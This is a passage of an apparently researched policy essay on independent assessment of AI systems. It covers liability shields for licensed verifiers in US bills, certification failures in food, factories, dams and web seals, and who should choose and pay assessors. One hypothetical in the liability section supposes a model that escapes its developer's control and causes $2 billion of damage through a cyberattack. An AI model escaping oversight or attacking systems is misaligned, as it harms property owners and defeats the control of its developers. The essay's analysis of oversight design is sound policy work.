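The protections in Connecticut and Texas help AI companies, but a bipartisan group in Congress led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan has proposed protecting assessors. The idea appeared in a June 2026 House discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), and again in a July House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July bill would require the largest AI developers to hire a federally licensed IVO to assess how well they control catastrophic risks.

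Nobody could sue that IVO under federal or state law over losses from such a catastrophe, as long as it held a licence when it did the assessment. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove both the misconduct and that it caused the harm by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules and guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

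The case for a shield is that the possible losses are enormous. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If an IVO faced a one-in-1,000 chance each year of having to pay $1 billion, a firm with enough money to pay would lose an average of $1 million a year. A firm with only $20 million could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $20,000 a year. Without a shield, the firms most willing to do the work may be those with the least to lose. Fear of large claims already makes EY cautious about AI assurance.

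But the shield goes further than this argument requires. Suppose an IVO knows that a model can escape its developer's control and leaves this out of its report. The model then carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property but seriously injures no one. The property owners could not sue the IVO, even if they could prove it had lied, because the exception covers only death and serious injury.

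The IVO's immunity also depends on how much harm the failure causes. An IVO could claim immunity if a failure seriously injured 60 people, but would face whatever claims ordinary law allows if the failure seriously injured 40 and did little damage to property. To qualify for immunity, an IVO might therefore argue in court that the accident was worse than the victims said.

The immunity also does little for an assessor that reports bad news. It covers losses from a catastrophe, which can follow when an IVO passes a dangerous model. If an IVO fails a safe model and delays its launch, the developer's lost sales do not come from a catastrophe, so the immunity would not stop the developer from suing. Assessors have reason to fear such suits, as CrowdStrike's case against NSS Labs showed. An immunity meant to encourage honest reports would first protect assessors that accurately report bad news.

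Proving wilful misconduct would be difficult in practice too. The injured person could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court had ruled on any such request. Until then, the injured person would have to rely mainly on the public version of the assessment, from which the developer may remove trade secrets and details of its safeguards. The June draft also required the complaint to set out detailed facts for every part of the claim, but the July bill drops that requirement.

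Victims could still sue the developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the bill preserves generally applicable state laws. The IVO could also lose its licence, and may not knowingly misrepresent anything important in its reports. But the fines in the bill's verification section, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to developers, not IVOs.

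A shield reduces one term in the honesty condition, the amount an assessor loses if someone exposes a lenient report. Suppose lawsuits account for $1 million of the $3 million in the earlier example. Without them, honesty pays only if the chance of exposure is above 5%, instead of 3.3%. Congress could offset this by making exposure more likely, for instance by having a second IVO repeat some of the tests. The July bill lets the government order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings.

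A cap on liability might serve the same purpose as a shield, with fewer drawbacks. If an IVO owed at most ten times its fee for careless work, it could insure against the loss but would still have some money at stake. Lawmakers could exclude deliberate deception from the cap, whether it led to injuries or property damage.

Readers of the official summaries could easily miss the shield. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions it in one sentence and omits the exception. The summary of the July bill doesn't mention the shield. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan did point out the shield in the June draft. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomed the July bill as the most complete federal framework so far. In September 2026 the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee,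 according to *US HB9925* on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan.

### When protection rewards care

Legal protection can draw companies into a voluntary scheme that they would otherwise avoid. An assessment produces a written list of faults, which a victim's lawyer may later use to show that the company knew about them. A company that never tested anything has no such list. Without legal protection to offset this risk, a cautious company lawyer may advise against looking for faults.

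Whether the liability cut rewards care or paperwork depends heavily on how often the assessor passes inadequate systems. In this example, the deployer again faces $1 million of expected harm and a possible 40% cut in liability, but it no longer gets a certificate automatically. The lax assessor from the earlier example passes 90% of inadequate systems, and the strict one passes 20%. Both pass 98% of adequate ones. The table shows the deployer's average total cost, assuming the real work makes its system adequate.

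| | Bare attempt at a certificate | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Lax assessor | $690,000 | About $726,000 |
| Strict assessor | $970,000 | About $726,000 |

The deployer saves about $36,000 by doing no real work with the lax assessor, but saves about $244,000 by doing the real work with the strict one. The two options cost the same when the assessor passes about 81% of inadequate systems. A legislature that offers legal protection therefore needs to find out how often assessors pass inadequate systems, such as through repeat tests, before it decides how much protection to give.

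Connecticut's requirement that the verification cover the specific harm in the lawsuit is one of the best parts of its pilot. Without this requirement, a company could get an easy certificate for data security and use it to defend itself in a lawsuit over dangerous medical advice. The pilot's rule on corrections is also valuable because it ties legal protection to repairs.

Even a well-designed protection has a cost for victims. In the first example, a strict certificate leads the deployer to prevent $300,000 of harm, but the people who are still harmed pay for $280,000 of their losses themselves, when under full liability they would have paid nothing. This may still be a good trade if few victims would have received compensation, since preventing an injury also helps people who would never have sued. It is harder to defend where most victims recover their losses.

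Connecticut lets companies use verification to defend themselves against lawsuits by injured people, but not against enforcement by the state. This keeps public enforcement strong, which matters to people whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. A state could instead reduce its own fines for companies that pass a strict assessment and leave private claims alone. That would reward the same work without reducing what injured people can recover, although it would only motivate companies that expect to be fined.

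## What certification in other industries shows

A law that rewards certified companies works only if unsafe systems seldom get a certificate. Private assessors have certified food, factories, dams and electrical goods for decades, and some have been much better than others at finding faults. Clients paid the assessors in both the best and worst cases, so the client-pays model alone cannot explain the difference.

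### A melon farm with a score of 96%

In July 2011 an auditor spent about four hours at the packing shed of Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, and gave it a score of 96% and a "superior" rating. Within weeks, people who had eaten its cantaloupes began to fall ill with listeria, a bacterial infection. CBS News' *33 Listeria Deaths Is Final Tally Tied To Jensen Farms* reports a final count of 147 illnesses and 33 deaths.

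The farm chose Primus Labs from a large retailer's list of about ten acceptable auditors, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012). Primus subcontracted the audit to Bio Food Safety. KUNC's *Little Accountability In Food Safety Audits* (2012) points out that retailers required these audits but growers paid for them. Lytton and McAllister argue in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014) that suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get.

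The auditor noted on the first page of the audit that the farm put no antimicrobial solution in its melon wash water, although it had used chlorine the year before. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later named this as a probable cause of the outbreak. But the auditor deducted no points for it, because Primus took off points only when a company broke FDA regulations, and the FDA had issued only guidance for melons. Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions".

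Walzel had also consulted for the farm and carried out its 2010 audit himself, so he was partly reviewing his own work. The farm's owners said that after that audit he advised them to consider replacing a machine that cooled the melons with recirculating water. They bought second-hand potato equipment instead, which the FDA named as another probable cause. Walzel said he could not remember whether he had given any advice.

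The retailers could also have read the first page, but executives at the farm's distributor could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something. Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year, and 98.7% of those in 2010 ended in a pass. Suppose 5% of the sites were dangerous. Even if every site that failed was dangerous, just under 4% of those that passed would have been dangerous too.

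The Produce News' *Courts begin to weigh in on PrimusLabs motions to dismiss* reports that the farm went bankrupt and its owners pleaded guilty to six misdemeanours. Victims also sued Primus, although they had never hired it. Primus argued that the harm was outside its control, but a judge let dozens of cases go ahead, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin's *Judge Orders Cantaloupe Listeria Cases Against Primus Labs Move Forward*. In *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe*, the victims' lawyer, Marler, counted nine courts that accepted that Primus owed consumers a duty of care and three that did not. Primus settled every case before trial, so no jury decided whether the audit was careless. Still, the count suggests that an AI assessor's contract with its client may not protect it from lawsuits by third parties.

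The outbreak also changed what buyers asked for. When FDA inspectors visited the farm in September 2011, they took 39 samples and found listeria in 13 of them. Primus told the committee's staff that buyers would now require auditors to take such samples, and many retailers began testing the melons themselves.

### A factory in Karachi and a dam in Brazil

In September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Weeks earlier RINA, an Italian certification company, had certified the factory against SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Factories normally apply and pay for this certificate themselves and use it to reassure foreign buyers. Ali Enterprises' main buyer was KiK, a German discount chain. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) point out in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that some of the workers were trapped by locked emergency exits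 and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard.

The danger was therefore within scope, unlike the wash water at Jensen Farms. RINA had left the inspection to a Pakistani subcontractor and relied on it for information about the exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but emergency exits should open whatever the cause, so the finding does not excuse the certificate. KiK agreed to pay more than $5 million in compensation. RINA denied responsibility, and mediation with the victims' representatives ended without an agreement.

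Audit scope mattered in 2013, when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) reports that an assessor had audited a facility there but avoided liability because the code of conduct it audited against did not cover the building's structural safety.

In January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable. Its own engineers had calculated how thin the margin of safety was. Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, had chosen and paid TÜV SÜD.

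The main danger was liquefaction, in which waste that looks solid suddenly flows like a liquid. Engineers use a safety factor, the strength of the dam divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, and TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09. According to Brazilian prosecutors, another firm had refused to declare the dam stable earlier in 2018, and Vale then turned to TÜV SÜD. Investigators later obtained emails in which TÜV SÜD's engineers discussed the pressure from Vale to sign. Vale agreed to pay about $7 billion to settle with Brazilian authorities, and prosecutors charged employees of both companies. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.

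Better criteria might have saved the people who ate the melons, but they would not have helped at Brumadinho. The engineers there had already found the danger and needed to be able to refuse to sign without losing the client.

### Why disasters are a biased sample

Newspapers don't report the outbreaks that auditors prevent by failing dirty packing sheds. They report certificates that were followed by a disaster, and even a good assessor will issue some of those. If Primus's audits had failed half of all dangerous sites, half of the outbreaks at audited sites would still have followed a pass, and each would have looked like a scandal.

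The documents from a disaster can show how an assessment went wrong, but learning how often this happens and what makes it more likely requires studying many ordinary assessments.

### What 16,795 factory audits found

Short and colleagues obtained 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest auditors of working conditions. The factories most often made clothing, accessories, electronics and toys. Auditors looked for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits, and reported 6.5 violations on average. The researchers compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, so lasting differences between good and bad factories should not distort the results.

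| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | Nearly 0.5 more |

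Teams with more experienced auditors also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Neither postgraduate degrees nor unannounced visits made a clear difference.

In the factory study, who paid for the audit made only about as much difference as four training courses. In Gujarat, where pollution auditors had much the same conflict of interest, new rules cut false reports by about 80%. One likely reason for the larger effect is that Gujarat's plants had previously both chosen and paid their auditors. The factory study's buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that received the bill probably had little power to replace the auditor. If so, letting companies choose their assessors does more damage than having them pay. But the Gujarat rules changed several things at once, and nobody repeated the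 factory audits to check how many violations the auditors had missed.

In a second study of such audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when outsiders were more likely to expose bad conditions and when the factories' buyers were more sensitive to exposure. Factories also improved more when auditors were highly trained, especially in programmes that took a cooperative approach.

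### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

All these factories had an audit because a buyer wanted one. When companies decide for themselves whether to apply, a certificate can be a warning sign. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found this with the privacy seals that TRUSTe sold to websites for up to $7,999 a year.

Edelman checked about half a million of the most visited websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

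Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. Signing up at one certified site led to 485 emails a week. The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

In the example of 1,000 chatbots, even the lax assessor's certificate slightly raised the odds that a system was adequate. But a TRUSTe seal lowered the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 55%, because untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have one as trustworthy ones.

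This is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it suits least. Suppose a seal costs $5,000. A famous shop gains almost nothing from it, because customers already trust the shop. An honest but unknown shop gains $8,000, and a site that cheats its visitors gains $20,000. If 90% of cheats pass, a cheat can expect to gain $18,000 before the fee. If only 20% pass, it can expect $4,000, which is less than the fee, so it doesn't apply. But the low pass rate deters cheats only if applicants pay even when they fail. If a cheat pays only when it passes, applying is still worth $3,000 on average.

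TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, the seal could still be a bad sign. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are untrustworthy, and TRUSTe rejects 120 applicants, including half of the untrustworthy ones. Then 50 of the 880 certified sites, or 5.7%, are untrustworthy.

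A better defence of TRUSTe is that its criteria did not restrict junk mail or unwanted software, so it may have applied them correctly to sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general honesty, much as the furniture chain might take a data-security report as proof that a chatbot is safe. Enforcement was also weak. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required a member to change anything as a result of any of them. In 2014 TRUSTe settled federal charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly rechecks.

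A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. That is too few to establish that the seal indicated a trustworthy site. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that those with the seal were less trustworthy than those without it, though not clearly. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, later closed the programme to new ones, and did not grow into a large business.

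### Kosher food

Kosher certification became a large business. In 1925 New York City's markets department estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher did not meet Jewish dietary law. By the late 1930s the city and state had 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) describes how private agencies later did much better, mainly with packaged food, even though the food companies paid them.

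Companies had often paid local rabbis directly to certify their products as kosher. The Orthodox Union, the largest kosher agency, had companies pay its central office instead, and the office gave inspectors fixed salaries whether or not a product passed. Packaged food also made honest inspection cheaper per item, because a factory could spread the cost over many thousands of packets.

A shopper cannot see whether a biscuit is kosher, so someone else has to catch mistakes. About 12 million Americans buy kosher food because it is kosher. Only about 8% of them are religious Jews, but the most observant of these follow the certification agencies closely and pass on news of lapses. The agencies also watch each other, since one agency's certified flavouring may end up in another's certified cake. They compete fiercely for clients but share warnings about agencies with low standards and publish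 their own mistakes several times a month.

Many kosher inspectors believe that causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food is a grievous sin. AI assessors are unlikely to have such a strong moral motive to catch mistakes about something like a late fee.

Each year the Orthodox Union certifies half a million products, investigates about 500 suspicious uses of its symbol and acts on about 50 of them. That is one product in 10,000, but the figure comes from the agency and leaves out mistakes nobody noticed. Lytton acknowledges there is no objective measure of kosher standards. He also chose his cases because they had succeeded, so they are as biased a sample as the disasters.

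### Underwriters Laboratories

His other case is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and building materials. It began in 1894 with $350 of equipment and modest support from two organisations of fire insurers, according to UL's *Our History*. Insurers paid for fire damage, so they wanted to know which products started fires.

From 1916, UL's income came entirely from manufacturers' fees, so it too had a client-pays model. But insurers still required UL-approved materials as a condition of cover, and cities wrote UL's standards into their building codes. A manufacturer that found a more lenient laboratory would have gained little if insurers did not accept the result.

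UL also took its own precautions. It charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, which removed the reward for passing bad products and, as with the website seals, gave their makers less reason to apply. In its larger regions, it moved inspectors between routes to prevent what it called "unconscious carelessness". The later finding about returning factory auditors suggests this was sensible. Councils whose members had no commercial interest in the products had to approve test results.

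Lytton cites research on private safety standards from the 1970s and 1980s, including UL's. The research found the standards mostly reasonable and more often too strict than too lax, though it criticised some of UL's as too low. Most of the evidence on UL's methods comes from its early decades. Since then, competitors have taken some of its market, and in 2012 UL moved its testing and certification into for-profit businesses.

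### Which of these conditions AI assurance has

Brundage and colleagues write that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains. Jensen Farms passed its food audit with 96%, so matching the food industry would be a modest goal. The table compares the two successes with the bank's chatbot.

| Condition | Kosher food | UL | The bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
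| Visible failures | Rival agencies and observant buyers look for them | Fires are obvious, and insurers investigated them | Many wrong answers go unnoticed |
| Stable products | Recipes change, but agencies track ingredients | Factories make the same design repeatedly | The developer can change the model at any time |
| Agreed criteria | Most agencies share common standards | Insurers and cities adopted UL's standards | Several standards cover different things |
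| Attentive buyers | A small group follows the agencies closely | Insurers could refuse cover | The furniture chain sees a page or two |

Agreed criteria may come with time. Few existed for electrical goods when UL began, and engineers developed them by studying fires and testing materials. AI assessors could learn from failures in the same way, but they would need a shared record of failures, which they lack. Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for how developers should work with assessors are only beginning to form.

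Models that change after they are assessed are a harder problem. A UL inspector could visit a factory and compare the current product with the approved design. A bank may not know that its developer has changed the model, and so could not tell its assessor. Kosher agencies can handle changing recipes because they keep records of ingredients and return to the factories. To keep track of a changing model, an AI assessor would need at least prompt notice of every update.

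AI assurance does get some outside scrutiny. Academics and rival vendors have exposed weak guardrails, and anyone with access to a chatbot can test its answers, which a shopper cannot do with a biscuit. But the Jensen Farms case shows that information is not enough if buyers ignore it. Retailers sold the melons even though they had access to an audit that noted the missing wash on its first page.

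Firms that assess AI could also come to depend on each other, as kosher agencies do. A firm that certifies a bank's chatbot may rely on another firm's assessment of the underlying model, and a mistake in that assessment could embarrass both. This gives the first firm a reason to check the second one's work, which it can do if the developer lets it read the full report.

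## Who should choose and pay the assessor

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and the melon farm's auditor both depended on fees from the companies they assessed, but UL's clients had little reason to look for a more lenient laboratory. Choosing the assessor and paying it are separate powers, and a government can take either one from the client without taking the other. The main proposals for AI would give these powers to clients who pick from a licensed list, a regulator, customers or investors, insurers, or public inspectors. The proposals also differ in who bears the loss when an unsafe system passes, and whoever bears that loss has the best reason to want a strict assessment.

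### Client choice under a licence

The mildest reform lets companies keep choosing and paying their assessors but requires them to choose from firms licensed by a government. Clark and Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets is the best-known version. The government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of serious errors for chatbots that handle money. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve the target. Every company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the government withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

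Since the target is the same for everyone, private regulators are supposed to compete on price and method. One might read a sample of the bank's conversations each week, while another runs software that looks for wrong statements about fees. If both keep errors below the limit, the bank can safely choose the cheaper one. Supporters argue that agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). LawAI is a research organisation that opposes letting developers choose their own regulators.

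Fathom turned this thinking into model legislation. The early California version rewarded certification instead of requiring it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model. By July 2026 the bill no longer offered immunity, and a rewritten version became law that September. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework for IVOs that takes effect in January.

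If a licensed assessor wrongly passes the bank's chatbot, cardholders are harmed first, and the bank pays whatever they manage to claim. The assessor risks its licence, but that threat is weaker when it has few clients. Suppose an assessor has three clients, each worth $20 million, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client concerned by 50 percentage points. Reporting honestly would cost the assessor $10 million on average. Losing the licence would cost it $60 million, so honesty is more profitable only if a lenient report carries more than a one-in-six (16.7%) chance of losing the licence. For the assessor in the earlier example, whose business was less concentrated, a 3.3% chance of exposure was enough.

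A government may also hesitate to carry out its threat to remove an assessor. If it removes one of only three firms that can assess the most advanced models, that firm's clients will have to turn to the other two, which may have no spare staff. The scheme needs a target the government can measure. It could check the error rate of a bank's chatbot by repeating the test, but it can't judge IVOs by waiting to see whose clients cause fewer catastrophes.

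No regulatory market for AI has run long enough to provide evidence. UL's record is the closest substitute. Bova and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that licensing works only if the government finds out what private regulators miss.

Licensing by individual states also has a drawback. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and a companion bill because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. The association's members have an interest in fewer audits, but a company that needs a different licensed assessor in every state would pay several times for much the same work.

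### What the American laws and bills require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a licensed market for assessing catastrophic risk from models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large developer of such models would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A very large developer would also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's risk management were good enough.

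Illinois already has a law with an audit requirement. A New York bill would add one to the state's existing law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

| | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO | Illinois SB 315 | New York A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced July 2026 and sent to House committees | Same bill | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Introduced July 2026 and sent to committee |
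| Who needs an assessor | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | The developer, from accredited firms after 2028 |
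| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, with no fee rule in the section on IVOs | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, whatever the result |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | No financial interest | No financial stake in each other before 2029, then accreditation rules on conflicts |

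In all of them, the client chooses and pays. A rule that the fee cannot depend on the result stops only the crudest pressure. A developer could not offer $2 million for a pass and $1 million for a fail, but it could pay $2million either way and hire another firm next year if it fails. The rule therefore leaves the cost of a bad report in the honesty condition unchanged.

The FRONTIER Act has better rules for what happens after an assessment. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. The government would have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose verified models turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the IVO had reported the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This rule is sensible because it makes reporting weaknesses the best way for an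 IVO to protect its licence.

But the bill requires an IVO to show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" even though nearly all its verification fees would come from a few AI developers. IVOs would have to disclose their sources of income, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report yearly on their independence. Neither measure would stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a harsh report.

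The bill's standard also lets developers shop for a favorable IVO. It treats risk control as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could disagree about both the benefits and the risk given the same evidence, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the June discussion draft that came before the bill. The draft would have required large frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs for audits twice a year. The Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have issued and overseen the licences. The audit section would have expired after three years. The draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws specifically regulating AI model development, which could have displaced the Illinois law before its first audits.

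The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor. If Congress does not pass the Act before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. Its revenue threshold is $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law also requires auditors to be competent and that only the state's attorney general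 can enforce it. The same paper lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All three law firms sell advice on such laws.

The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) has some stronger provisions. The assessor would check whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk matched what it found, and would publish a summary itself instead of leaving that to the client. The state could revoke an assessor's accreditation and could bar its staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for a period after they leave. However, the explicit ban on financial stakes covers only the years before 2029. After that, any ban would have to come from the state's accreditation rules. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first.

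Developers have also proposed rules. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a framework from Anthropic, one of the companies such laws would cover. Under the framework, independent evaluators would publish a review of the developer's risk report. Apart from confidential information, they could generally publish whatever they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. This would make lenient work easier to expose, but the developer would still hire the evaluator.

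Virginia has moved more slowly. The General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study a framework for IVOs and report by November 1, 2026. The commission had to consider the risks, available measurements, existing standards, other states' practices and the cost, but was not required to consider who should choose or pay the assessor. Regardless of its recommendations, no company in Virginia will have to hire an IVO unless the legislature passes another law.

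The FRONTIER Act, the Illinois law and the New York bill leave out almost every company that only uses AI, including the bank and the furniture chain. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, saying that the federal bill focuses on a "handful of companies". Other laws cover some deployers because of what their systems do. For example, California's SB 1119 requires outside child-safety audits of companion chatbots (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

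### Assignment from a common fund

Gujarat's pollution experiment, in which false reports fell by about 80%, is the best evidence for taking the choice of assessor away from the client. Under a similar scheme for AI, each company would pay a levy to a regulator, which would pick the assessor and set the scope of the assessment.

This would prevent most shopping. With one strict assessor instead of three secret attempts, an inadequate chatbot's chance of a certificate falls from 49% to 20%. If the regulator also decides what the assessor must test, the bank can no longer leave late fees out of the test.

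The levy has to cover checks as well as assessments. If each assessment costs $20,000 and a second team checks one in ten by repeating it, assessing and checking 1,000 chatbots would cost $22 million, or an average of $22,000 per chatbot. The regulator could base the levy on the number of conversations each chatbot handles, so that a dental practice pays much less than a bank.

Cardholders still bear the harm from a wrong pass, and the assessor loses future assignments only if the repeat tests reveal its mistake. Some body other than the regulator should run those tests, because the regulator chose the assessor and would expose its own bad choice by publicising a bad assessment.

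Random assignment is harder for the most advanced models because few firms can assess them, and each needs months to learn how a developer works. Changing assessors every year would waste much of that effort. A regulator could instead appoint a firm for a fixed term of perhaps four years and not let the developer end it early. The regulator would also have to stop the developer from offering the firm consulting work afterwards, because a firm hoping for that work would still have a reason to please the developer.

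Assignment also has political opponents, since an industry that would lose its choice of assessor has good reason to argue for more study. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan by Senator Al Franken under which a board would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC has never put it into practice.

### Payment by customers or investors

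A furniture chain that hires its own assessor can insist on questions about late fees, whatever the bank prefers. The 16,795 factory audits support this arrangement, since auditors reported somewhat more violations when buyers paid than when factories did.

The difficulty is free-riding, which means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it. Suppose 40 shops use the bank's store card, each would gain $3,000 from knowing whether the chatbot is safe, and a good assessment costs $50,000. Together the shops would gain $120,000, so the assessment is worth buying. But no shop would buy it alone, and each would rather let the others pay and then read the result itself.

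The shops could agree that the assessment will go ahead only if 20 of them pay $2,500 each. Each of the 20 would gain $500 after paying, but a shop that didn't pay would gain the full $3,000. If too many refuse to pay, nobody gets an assessment. Credit rating agencies stopped charging investors for much the same reason.

Keeping the result secret would make more shops pay, but it would also hide the result from cardholders. A better solution is for a trade body to collect the money through every shop's membership fee. Consumer groups use a softer version, where enough people subscribe to fund tests that others also hear about.

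Whoever pays the assessor may also want an inaccurate assessment, as some investors did with credit ratings. For example, if the assessor wrongly passes the chatbot, the chain loses some goodwill, but its customers pay the late fees.

Investors in an AI developer bear more of the loss when a model fails, but only up to the value of their shares. If an accident wipes out the company, an investor with a $10 billion stake loses $10 billion whether the harm to others is $20 billion or $200 billion. Having investors pay the assessor is therefore poorly suited to catastrophic risk, even if free-riding were not a problem.

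### Payment by insurers

LawAI proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would choose the assessor and pay the fee out of the premium. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that passed a dangerous model to win the business would have to pay the resulting claims.

Competition among insurers can then reward strict assessment, which is close to the opposite of what happens when clients reward lenient assessors. Suppose 800 of 1,000 chatbots are adequate and each leads to $20,000 a year in claims, while each of the 200 inadequate ones leads to $80,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge an average of $32,000 to cover the claims. A rival with a reliable $5,000 test can insure the adequate chatbots for $25,000, including the test. The first insurer is left with the inadequate ones, so it has to start testing too.

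But an insurer tests only when testing costs less than paying claims. If the test cost $15,000, the rival would have to charge $35,000 and would attract nobody.

Insurers played this role before UL existed. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company insured factory boilers and sent its own inspectors. AI failures can be harder to notice than a boiler explosion, though, and a software update can change an AI system after it has been inspected.

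#### Exclusions and thin data

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, released optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Specialist cover does exist, including AIUC's, but the exclusions suggest that if the law required companies to buy cover, some could find no seller, or only a policy that excludes the risks that matter.

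One reason for caution is that many deployers share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 chatbots, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and $20 million would cover the claims in more than 99% of years. If all the chatbots use one model and a faulty update breaks them together, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in 100.

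Insurers also have few past losses to learn from. To estimate a claim rate to within about 20%, an insurer needs roughly 100 claims. If 1% of chatbots lead to a claim each year, the insurer would have to follow 10,000 chatbots for a year, and by then developers would probably have replaced the models. Without this data, an insurer has to trust an assessor's judgement.

#### The record of cyber insurance

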